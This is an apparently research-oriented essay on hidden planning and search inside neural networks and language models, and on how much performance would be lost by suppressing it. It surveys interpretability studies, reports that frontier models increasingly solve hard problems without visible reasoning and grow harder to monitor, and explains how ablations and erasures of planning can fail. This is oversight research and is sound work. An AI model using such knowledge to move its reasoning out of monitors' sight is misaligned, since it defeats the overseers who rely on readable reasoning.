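A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass, so a model that needs more steps has to write down intermediate results and read them back in on the next pass. A thousand tokens of reasoning give it a thousand more passes, and anyone can read the intermediate results.

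Written reasoning gives a language model extra passes and intermediate results to build on, as tree search does for AlphaZero, and losing it can hurt performance as badly as losing the search. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested language models with and without written reasoning on a route-finding puzzle. Several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The model receives a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way there. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-32B learned to solve branches longer than five steps when fine-tuned on final answers alone. Models that learned to write out the route solved branches of twenty steps, the longest in the experiment, after 20 training updates.

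AlphaZero's search is a program that someone wrote, but no such program surrounds a language model that reasons in text. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and they determine what to write next, when to drop an idea and when to stop. Written reasoning is therefore not external search as defined here, nor is it hidden in the activations, since it is visible as text. It also doesn't have to be a search. The chess model of Schultz and colleagues writes out a tree of alternatives, but the models in the route-finding experiment wrote a single route from the end of the branch back to the centre.

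Turning off MCTS removes a procedure whose every step is known, whereas telling a language model to answer immediately removes only the written reasoning. The network that produced the reasoning remains, and some of what it learned may work without the text. Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer, which could handle only three steps when trained on final answers alone. When they had it write out the route during training and then gradually removed the written steps, it solved branches of six steps, at least in puzzles with two branches. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same kind of internalization with counters.

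A model that answers without written reasoning may still make more than one pass. If the answer is a poem or a program, the model writes it token by token and can build on what it has written so far, but it can't go back and change anything. If the last word of a line has to rhyme, the model must either prepare for that word or find one that fits when it gets there.

### Preparing a word in advance

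Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call these two strategies planning and improvisation. They started from a finding by researchers at the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The Anthropic researchers found that representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead.

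To look for this in other models, Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into thousands of features, many of them with a recognizable meaning. A feature counts as planning if it passes two tests:

1. *Future-token encoding.* When the researchers pass the feature's direction through the model's output layer, a token that comes later in the text ranks among the top candidates.
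2. *Precursor influence.* The researchers weaken the feature at an earlier position by replacing the activations **h** with **h** − α**w**, where **w** is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. The model then writes on from there. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the target must change, and the target must disappear.

A feature that passes the first test but matters only immediately before the target token counts as improvisation. Passing both tests is evidence of look-ahead but not of internal search, because neither test checks whether the model compared the target with any alternative.

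The researchers ran both tests on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the same first line, the version tuned to follow instructions ended its couplet with "a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. One group of features responded to the sounds of the rhyme and another to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and they combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. The small model seems to have improvised the kind of rhyme that Haiku planned.

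Results were more mixed in programming. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves and classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither. In one planned task, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for that "1" is already active just before the model writes the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

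Some of the evidence is less convincing. Another task asks for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The model has done very little computation by that point, so the feature can hardly contain a decision about which formula to use. Suppressing it may just garble the question. In a third task, a feature for the word "sort" appears in a much later layer, just before the code begins, which is a more plausible place for a plan. The researchers did exclude cases in which the target already appeared in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense.

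The researchers also tested the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been distributed at random across the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planned tasks about 1.3% of the time. However, the planned tasks may be harder. The base model does plan, but sometimes badly. In the tetrahedral task, it prepared both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

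Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test for planning than Nainani and colleagues, who require only that the words before the target change when the plan disappears. Hanna and Ameisen also require the plan to shape those words so that the target fits. They argue that being able to read a future token from the activations is not enough, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports this distinction. In three families of models, information about a coming rhyme becomes easier to read at line breaks as the models grow, but only some of them develop places where that information drives the output.

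Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" rather than "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at producing "an", and strengthening those features made the models better at it.

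The result was weaker for rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the words the models would otherwise have written. The models had a rhyme ready but did not write the rest of the line to fit it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

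Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the chess network T82 uses a general procedure or many special cases. In these language models, the evidence favours special cases.

### How far ahead, and how many routes

Tests for a particular future word miss plans that consist of something vaguer. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead measured how much the computation on the prompt has in common with the model's later decisions. They used mutual information, which for two variables A and B is

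I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum, taken over all pairs of values, is zero if A and B are independent and grows the more knowing one helps predict the other. Activations contain too many numbers to calculate it directly, so the researchers trained additional networks to compress each block of activations into one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

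One study trained models with the design of GPT-3 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on several kinds of text, and found that how far ahead they prepare depends on the task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the link between the prompt and later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial strength after ten tokens. In a route-finding task, where the model has to name every node between a start and a goal, the link stayed strong. For routes with two intermediate nodes, the computation on the prompt was more informative about the second node than the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

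The route-finding graphs also had two correct routes and one decoy that shared no intermediate nodes. When a model had found one correct route, the researchers compared how much information its computation on the prompt contained about the other correct route and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the computation contained more about the other correct route than about the decoy. Some models learned to predict one token at a time, and others learned to predict several at once, which encourages look-ahead.

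| Nodes in route | Training | Unused route compared with decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios exceed 1, so the models retain some information about a correct answer they don't give. Each setting has its own codes, so the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 doesn't necessarily mean that the models keep alternatives open only a fifth as well on longer routes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare results within a setting and do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

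Representing a second route is one part of internal search, but a model could produce these ratios without comparing the routes. It could mark every node from which the goal is reachable, which would distinguish both correct routes from the decoy, and then follow whichever marked node came up first. The researchers did not erase the traces of the unused route to see whether the model's choice changed, so those traces may not affect the decision.

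### Harder problems without any working

These experiments used small or older models. Evidence about the newest models comes mostly from testing them with their written reasoning turned off. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading models in its pre-release tests increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests had reached problems of about 6 minutes at most.

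The ability seems to come with ordinary progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ) )

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of N tokens before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. A developer who only wants a better predictor of text should therefore expect more hidden reasoning as well. The correlation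 leaves open whether hidden reasoning is what makes the predictions better, or whether both improve because the models are larger and have learned from more data.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The Sokoban network DRC(3,3) also runs its layers repeatedly. Looping allows longer chains of hidden steps before the model has to write anything, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take per token.

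The drop in performance from turning off written reasoning is a poor measure of how much a model plans internally. Suppose one generation of models solves 80% of a set of problems with written reasoning and 20% without it, while the next solves 90% and 70%. The drop shrinks from 60 points to 20. Someone who treated this drop as the value of planning would conclude that planning had become less important, but the new model may just be doing more of it internally. Preventing that internal planning could then reduce performance more than it would have in the older model, even though turning off written reasoning reduces it less.

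The loss from removing written reasoning could also grow if written reasoning improved faster than hidden reasoning. AISI's mathematics figures cover only problems solved without written steps, so they can't be used to tell whether the loss has grown or shrunk. They do show that the score without written reasoning can rise a great deal from one model to the next, and the comparison treats that score as performance without planning.

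### Many steps along a single route

The minutes measure how hard a problem is for students, so the jump from 6 minutes to 40 doesn't by itself show an increase in hidden search. A student might spend most of the time on approaches that fail, while a model might recognize the right approach and need only a few steps to carry it out. Or the model might try several approaches at once and get the same score.

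The route-finding puzzle of Xu and colleagues shows how a model can take several hidden steps without searching. A program that started at the centre would have to explore the branches until it found the one with the right end point. Working back from the end point involves no choices, because each node has only one neighbour closer to the centre.

This seems to be what the small transformer learned. Xu and colleagues measured the share of its attention to the connections that went to those on the correct branch. If attention were spread evenly over k branches of equal length, that share would be 1/k. In the puzzles with three or more branches that the transformer solved, the share was much higher, and the attention moved from the end point towards the centre from layer to layer.

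The larger models' mistakes suggest that they use the same method. On branches longer than those in their training, they often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the centre, as if they had started at the end point and run out of steps. In one Qwen model, these mistakes made up 95% of its errors.

With written reasoning off and a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 managed branches of seven steps. Xu and colleagues infer that scale alone does little to improve hidden planning, and they expected the limit to persist in stronger models. But their paper predates AISI's results for Astra. The limit also depends on training. They cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones. Their puzzle also rules out the shortcuts and background knowledge that can help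 in mathematics, so Astra could solve much harder mathematical problems than earlier models whether or not it can plan much further ahead.

Language models show only incomplete hints of search. Haiku had two rhymes available, and suppressing one made it use the other. Gemma's base version had similarly prepared for two formulas. But internal search also requires the model to evaluate its candidates, and these experiments don't show that either model did. Haiku may have chosen "rabbit" just because a carrot in the first line made that word more likely, without assessing the lines that the two rhymes would lead to. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a dead end counted against the route that led there.

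## Why the loss from removing external search does not bound the cost of suppressing internal search

The Leela and Sokoban results show that a network can plan internally with or without an external search program. A system can therefore have external search, internal planning, both or neither. Published comparisons cover only the two cases with internal planning, but the cost of suppressing it also depends on how well systems perform in the two cases without it.

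### Four arrangements, two of them tested

Let V(e, i) be a system's performance, where e is 1 if external search is on and 0 if it is off, and i is 1 if the network plans internally and 0 if it does not.

| | Network plans internally | Network does not plan internally |
|---|---|---|
| External search on | V(1,1) | V(1,0) |
| External search off | V(0,1) | V(0,0) |

Running Leela with and without its tree search gives V(1,1) and V(0,1), because the same network makes the choices in both cases. The loss people quote is V(1,1) − V(0,1). The cost of suppressing internal planning is V(1,1) − V(1,0) in a system that keeps its search program, and V(0,1) − V(0,0) in a system that has none. Calculating these costs requires V(1,0) and V(0,0), the values with internal planning suppressed, which nobody has measured.

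Some invented scores show how much this matters.

| | V(1,1) | V(0,1) | V(1,0) | V(0,0) | Loss from removing external search | Internal cost, external search on | Internal cost, external search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 60 | 98 | 57 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| System B | 100 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 40 | 30 | 55 |

Both systems score 100 with the search program on and 60 with it off, so an experimenter who can only switch that program on and off cannot distinguish them. But suppressing internal planning lowers the score by only 2 in System A, while in System B it lowers the score by 55 and ruins the bare network. The observed loss of 40 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss from suppressing internal planning.

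The usual experiment also changes the wrong component. It switches off the search program but leaves internal planning intact, so the system only moves down the left-hand column. Suppressing internal planning would move the system from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

### Substitutes and complements

The missing numbers could be almost anything because the two kinds of search affect each other's usefulness. The quantity

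D = [V(1,1) − V(0,1)] − [V(1,0) − V(0,0)]

compares what external search adds to a network that plans with what it adds to one that doesn't. D is −1 in System A and −25 in System B. A negative value means that the two kinds of search are substitutes, each worth more when the other is missing. A positive value means that they are complements. Even a value of zero would not rescue the inference. It would mean that internal planning is worth the same with and without the search program, but that worth could still be 2 points or 200.

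In the knight puzzle, the network and the tree search can substitute for each other. The network may represent the rook's mate in a single forward pass, or the tree search may find it after a few hundred simulations. Either is enough to find the sacrifice, so removing one has little effect as long as the other remains.

Complementarity arises because the search program runs the network repeatedly, several hundred times in a search with 400 simulations. If each run looks two moves ahead, the search benefits from information about moves beyond the edge of its tree. Suppressing that look-ahead would make every evaluation worse. Suppose a third invented system also scores 100 and 60, but has 50 for V(1,0) and 40 for V(0,0). D is then +30, and losing internal planning lowers the score by 50 points with the search program running and only 20 without it.

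There is evidence that search and training can substitute for each other in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and let saved copies play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much computation in training made up for about fifteen times less computation during play, down to a tree of a single node. Jones had not expected the two to be so easy to exchange, and suggests this is because a search during play deals with only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The experiment did not examine the networks' activations, so we can't tell whether the extra training taught them to search internally or simply to recognize more patterns.

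Schultz and colleagues come closer to filling all four cells, although they remove the whole network rather than just its planning. They rated a plain tree search that chooses and evaluates moves by random play, their language model alone, and the two combined. The ratings below use 100 simulations for both kinds of tree search and set the plain one to 0 in each game.

| Game | Plain tree search | Network alone | Both | Loss without search | Loss without network |
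|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 1367 | 1435 | 68 | 1435 |
| Chess960 | 0 | 1278 | 1377 | 99 | 1377 |
| Hex | 0 | 713 | 884 | 171 | 884 |
| Connect Four | 0 | 98 | 342 | 244 | 342 |

The games with the smallest loss from removing search have the largest loss from removing the network. Ratings from different games are not on a common scale, and the network without search used a slightly weaker way of scoring moves in Hex and Connect Four. But the two losses can be compared within each game, and their ratio ranges from about 21 in chess to 1.4 in Connect Four. Predicting the value of one component from the value of the other would have given badly wrong results. The last column overstates the value of internal planning, because removing the network removes its knowledge of the game as well as any planning it does.

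### Different amounts and kinds of search

External and internal search also differ so much in scale that a measurement of one is a doubtful guide to the other. A programmer can choose the number of external simulations. When Schultz and colleagues raised it from 100 to 2,000, their system's chess rating rose from 1435 to 1707, so the loss from switching the search off grew from 68 points to 340. The network itself didn't change, so the loss from suppressing any planning inside it stayed the same. The loss from removing external search therefore can't be a measure of what the network does.

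The amount of internal search can't be adjusted the way external search can, and a fixed number of layers limits how much the network can do. A few rough evaluations inside a forward pass presumably improve play less than thousands outside it. But the first few evaluations may catch the most common blunders, and the network performs those evaluations for every position.

External and internal search also differ in the accuracy of the world model, meaning whatever predicts the result of a move. AlphaZero's search program applies the rules of chess and never misplaces a piece. Schultz and colleagues also ran a version in which the language model predicted each new position. It was right for 99.6% of randomly generated boards, which look nothing like normal games, and for practically all puzzle positions. If errors were independent, even the random-board rate would give a fully correct ten-move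 line about 96% of the time. A forward pass may not contain a complete board to check. The Sokoban network plans each box's route separately, so it can miss a conflict that an exact simulation would reveal.

In a hand-written search, the programmer also specifies what counts as success. Reversing the sign of the game's result would make the program try to lose, although it relies on learned value estimates that may be wrong. The Sokoban network has no obvious place for such a change, because its preference for a route lies in the strength of activity along that route. People want to suppress internal search because of this difference, but a rating doesn't measure it.

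Finally, external search needs a way to simulate an action's results and a way to score them. Board games provide both, but Schultz and colleagues consider how to design good value functions for general conversation an open question. Language models still prepare rhymes and pieces of code in advance without being given a simulator. Many of the tasks where people might want to suppress internal planning therefore have no external search to remove, so the proxy can't provide an estimate for them.

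### The gap between two best networks

The right-hand column of the four-cell table needs a more careful definition, because an existing network with its planning cut out may be much worse than a network that learned to manage without planning. Let F(R) be the set of all networks that someone could train with resources R, which include data, computation, memory and number of layers. Let F₀(R) be those networks in the set that do no internal planning, and let S(f) be the score of network f, with external search either on for every network or off for every network. The suppression cost is

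C(R) = max S(f) over F(R) − max S(f) over F₀(R)

The cost of suppressing internal search can never be negative, since every network in F₀(R) also belongs to F(R). The cost is zero if the best network in F(R) does not plan.

The formula is adapted from one in statistics. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) define the importance of an input feature as the accuracy of the best possible predictor minus the accuracy of the best predictor that ignores that feature. They applied this to features of HIV proteins that help predict whether the virus resists an antibody. They defined importance without reference to a particular prediction program because a valuable feature can look unimportant in a program that makes little use of it.

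A predictor ignores a feature if changing the feature never changes its answer, so whether it does depends only on its inputs and outputs. One complication in carrying this idea over to planning is that membership of F₀(R) depends on how a network computes its answers. People who disagree about what counts as search can therefore disagree about which networks belong to the set.

The cost of suppressing planning also depends on resources. Williamson and colleagues allow almost any predictor, however complicated. But with unlimited memory and training, a lookup table could store the best move for every position, and the cost of suppressing planning would be zero in every game. Suppression can have a cost only because resources are limited, so a figure for C(R) means little without the R at which it was measured.

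### Why ablation gives a different number

Ablation measures reliance, which is a property of one trained network, whereas suppression cost compares two networks. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, make a similar distinction for input variables. Their "model reliance" is a model's error after scrambling a variable divided by its normal error, so a value of 2 means that the error doubles. They distinguish this from fitting one model with the variable and another without it, then comparing the results. That comparison does not measure how much either model depends on the variable. Suppression cost is more like this comparison than like model reliance.

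Reliance is often the larger of the two, because the ablated network has had no chance to adapt. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows this on an artificial dataset where only 4 of 16 input features carry information. When the model was retrained after each removal, its performance did not fall until informative features were removed, after 75% of the inputs were gone. Without retraining, performance fell much earlier, even though the removed features carried no information, because the model was given inputs unlike its training data. Clearing the Sokoban network's path channels may have done some damage of the same kind.

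Even a model's total dependence on a mechanism is weak evidence about what it could have learned instead. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on an artificial prediction task, while switching off the same number of other heads did little harm. These models had no working substitute, but a model that never had the heads might have learned one. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a method that discourages such copying from the start of training by leaving out of the loss every token that the model could predict this way (13.2 billion of 41.7 billion tokens). Comparing a model trained like this with a normal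 one comes closer to measuring the cost of suppression, although the model also gets direct feedback on almost a third fewer tokens and may still learn some copying.

If the ablation were perfectly clean and the experimenter applied it to the best network in F(R), reliance would be at least as large as the suppression cost. The ablated network would itself be a network without planning, so the best network without planning would score at least as well.

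The loss from switching off planning can understate the suppression cost if the tested network is not the best one the same resources could have produced. Suppose a network scores 60 and drops to 55 when its planning is switched off, so its reliance on planning is 5. If the same resources could have produced a planning network that scores 90, but a planning-free network that scores at most 65, the suppression cost is 25. The loss is small because the tested network hadn't learned to plan well.

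Part of the planning can also survive. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in how a language model with 7 billion parameters recalls facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they overwrote the output of one attention layer, a later layer often made up part of the loss by contributing more to the answer. Some of the feed-forward layers, which normally dampen the leading answer, also dampened it less. If a chess network has similar backups for its look-ahead, switching off one mechanism would understate the loss from removing them all.

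Retraining a network after an ablation does not necessarily show how much performance is lost by suppressing planning. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a model retrained after input features are removed can use the remaining information to reach surprisingly high accuracy. Similarly, a network retrained after its planning is ablated could score well because it has found a way to play well without planning, and the score would then correctly indicate a small loss. But training could also rebuild the planning in another part of the network, and the score would then not measure performance without planning.

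Fisher and colleagues recommend studying all models that perform nearly as well as the best, since these may rely on a variable to very different degrees. The same approach gives a one-sided test for planning. If even one network without internal planning scored within 3 points of the best, that would prove that suppressing planning need not lower the score by more than 3 points. A low score would prove much less, because someone might train a better network without planning.

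### Whether training favours inner search

If internal search is a poor use of a network's limited computation, the best network will hardly search, and suppressing search will barely reduce its performance. Ivan Vendrov argues for something close to this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Hubinger and colleagues had reasoned that training favours search because a search procedure is much shorter than a list of all the answers it can find. Vendrov replies that human programmers prefer short programs because their time is expensive, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, does not select for shortness. For example, bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow.

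A network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov imagines 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Comparing candidates uses resources that the network could otherwise use for a better way of choosing directly. Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. Sokoban is arguably another such domain, so the search that Taufeeque and colleagues later found in a Sokoban-playing network does not contradict Vendrov's post. Vendrov also expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search, but was unsure because the network learns to imitate the results of a search.

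In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) replies that Vendrov has an unnecessarily wasteful kind of search in mind. Someone who is short of time and planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a gap in the calendar, then chooses a shop near wherever they will be, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips and picking the best. Starting with the tightest constraint eliminates most plans before the person has considered any in detail.

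People can also produce such shortcuts for new problems by dropping some of the constraints and solving what is left. The shortest route through a maze without walls is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try first in the real maze. The same guide works for any exit, and johnswentworth expects that shortcuts generally depend much more on the environment than on the goal. A network could then learn a modest number of them and use them for many goals, which would make search more efficient than Vendrov assumed.

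The second argument is that route-finding is recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into a route to San Francisco and a route from there to Seattle, and finding each part is again a route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve the parts by calling itself, so training should be more likely to produce one general procedure than many special ones.

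Vendrov found the argument about shortcuts strong, and became much more inclined to expect networks to learn efficient forms of search. Vendrov accepted the argument about recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights again on a smaller problem, and not for ordinary transformers. This limitation is less reassuring than it was in 2022 if GPT-6 Astra runs its layers repeatedly, as reported. Vendrov still rejected the original argument from compactness because, in Vendrov's view, training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied in a comment that the two may be nearly the same.

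The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, which is close to the definition of internal search used here. For johnswentworth, anything that accepts a wide range of goals and returns suitable plans is a search, even if it considers very few candidates. A method that suppressed only the comparison of candidates might leave this second kind mostly intact, in which case it would cause a smaller loss than a method that suppressed both.

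Training might produce a network that searches because such networks are easier to find, even if a planning-free network would have scored just as well. The performance loss from suppressing search would then be zero, although ablating search in the trained network would still lower its score. The evidence from Leela and Sokoban shows that training can produce internal planning under a fixed computing budget, which counts against the boldest reading of Vendrov's title. It does not show how well the best planning-free network would perform.

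### Uses of the existing comparison

Comparisons with external search switched off do show that a developer can build a strong chess player without it, whether or not the player's network searches internally. The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly the same as AlphaZero's 95.6% with tree search.

The comparisons also give a lower limit on the cost of removing both kinds of search together, because

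V(1,1) − V(0,0) = [V(1,1) − V(0,1)] + [V(0,1) − V(0,0)]

The first bracket is the observed loss. If internal planning does not make the bare network worse, the second bracket cannot be negative, so the total is at least the observed loss. It is 43 in System A and 95 in System B.

Measurements of how playing strength changes with external search could help to estimate the loss from suppressing internal planning alone, if someone found out how many external simulations that planning is worth. Jones measured a similar exchange rate in Hex, but between training and simulations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chess network's internal planning were worth ten simulations. The ratings reported by Schultz and colleagues, which rise by 198 points between 100 and 1,000 simulations, could then be used to convert simulations into rating points.

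The result would depend heavily on what "ten" meant. If internal planning is worth ten additional simulations per move, a system without it would need 1,010 simulations to match a system with it that runs 1,000. At the rate above, the loss would be less than one Elo point. If internal planning makes every simulation as useful as ten, suppressing it would reduce a system with 1,000 simulations to the level of one with 100, a loss of 198 points. Measurements at several search budgets could distinguish these cases. The conversion table would still come from an intact network, and a network without internal planning might gain more or less from each extra simulation.

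## What existing attempts to remove or prevent internal planning take out

To estimate how much performance a network loses when its planning is suppressed, researchers need to produce networks that do no planning. Several existing techniques disrupt or discourage planning, though most were developed for other purposes. These techniques usually remove only some of a network's planning, along with things unrelated to planning.

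A clean removal would be complete, leaving no internal planning in any layer or kind of situation; specific, leaving everything else the network can do intact; and lasting, so that further training doesn't bring the planning back. Completeness alone is easy to achieve. Setting all the weights of the chess network T82 to zero would remove its look-ahead, but it would also remove its ability to play chess. Estimating how much performance is lost by removing planning also requires a fair comparison. The network without planning needs the same data, computation, number of parameters and care in tuning as the one with it. Otherwise, those differences also contribute to the gap between their scores.

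### Cutting planning out of a trained network

Ablation is often not specific because it gives later layers values that never occur in normal use. If an activation always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to 0 removes the information it carried but also gives the next layer an input unlike any in training. Either change could cause a drop in performance. An experimenter can instead insert the average value or the value from another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on this choice and on whether the experimenter measures probability, the difference between raw scores, or accuracy.

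*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. In some of its constructed examples, the altered activations switch on a hidden pathway that is inactive in normal use, yet the output changes exactly as the experimenter predicted. An experiment could therefore seem to confirm that a network relies on a planned move when a hidden pathway actually caused the change. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration of such dormant pathways and a later dispute over how common they are in practice.

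Many components also have more than one function. In the Sokoban network, the path channels that hold routes also hold some information about targets and walls, so clearing them removes that information too. Similarly, deleting T82's rook heads would stop the network from computing what a rook could do on h4 two moves later, and presumably also what the rooks attack now.

Ablating a component may not fully remove its function, because other components may take over. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation even in language models trained without dropout, a technique that might teach a network to keep backups by switching off random parts of it during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes tests of individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. For many heads, removal changed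 the output less than the head's own contribution would suggest, though the repair was only partial. This happened even with heads in the last layer, so compensation by later layers cannot fully explain it.

Self-repair makes the measured loss smaller, while unnatural activations and lost side functions make it larger. An experimenter can't correct for these effects without knowing the size of each.

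An ablation may not last either. Researchers disrupted planning in T82, the Sokoban network and Gemma but didn't train the networks afterward, so their results don't show how soon the planning would come back. In the Sokoban network, it might come back quickly. The connections that let the network choose between two routes formed within the first 19 million of its 2 billion training steps, which is less than 1% of its training. An ablated network might need even less because most of its other machinery would still be intact.

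Erasure is a more targeted form of ablation. If a probe reads a planned move from the activations **h** along a direction **w**, the experimenter can subtract the part of **h** that lies along **w**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, use this operation to measure what individual features do in a language model. After the operation, **h**′ · **w** is zero, so the probe that uses **w** can no longer detect the move. But the network may have a second copy of the move in another direction or on another square, or compute it again in a later layer.

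The network may also store the move in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, two activations might have the same sign when the rook should go to h4 and opposite signs when it should go elsewhere. Neither activation alone reveals the move, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases, but a feed-forward layer can easily tell them apart. A more flexible probe could decode the move, but it might also compute the move from the position, which would make a network without a plan appear to have one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a proof that a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, which is an extreme version of this problem. It is therefore hard to show that an erasure is complete. An erasure may also remove other information, because the direction for "the rook will go to h4" may overlap with the direction for "the rook attacks h4".

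Cutting off a network's late layers is the crudest of these methods. In T82 it removes everything the late layers do but leaves the middle layers, where the third move's square already matters. The comparison is also unfair because T82 learned to finish its work in 15 layers, whereas a network trained with 11 from the start would have learned to finish in 11.

### Limits on depth and memory

Restricting the network's architecture before training avoids some of these problems. The network can adapt to the restriction as it trains, and further training can't restore what the architecture rules out. The usual proposals limit the number of layers or the memory carried between steps, on the grounds that search takes many steps.

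Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work out how many steps such limits allow. They count the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out before it has to produce something people can read. Operations that can run side by side count only once. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps: four sums of pairs, then two, then one. For a transformer with L layers, activation vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the length of the chain grows at most in proportion to

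L (log T + log D)

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated upper bound on steps in a row is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The bound is only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, likewise find that serial depth in models with public weights mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

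A cap on sequential steps still leaves room for search, because search can be wide instead of deep. With about 30 moves available each turn, a typical chess position leads to about 27,000 lines of play three turns long. A network could generate and score these lines in parallel. Picking the best of 30 moves takes five rounds of pairwise comparisons, so working back through three turns takes 15. The network would have to be enormously wide, but a cap on sequential steps would not rule it out. The chess network BT4 seems to assess its candidate moves on separate parallel tracks, which suggests that real networks do something similar on a small scale.

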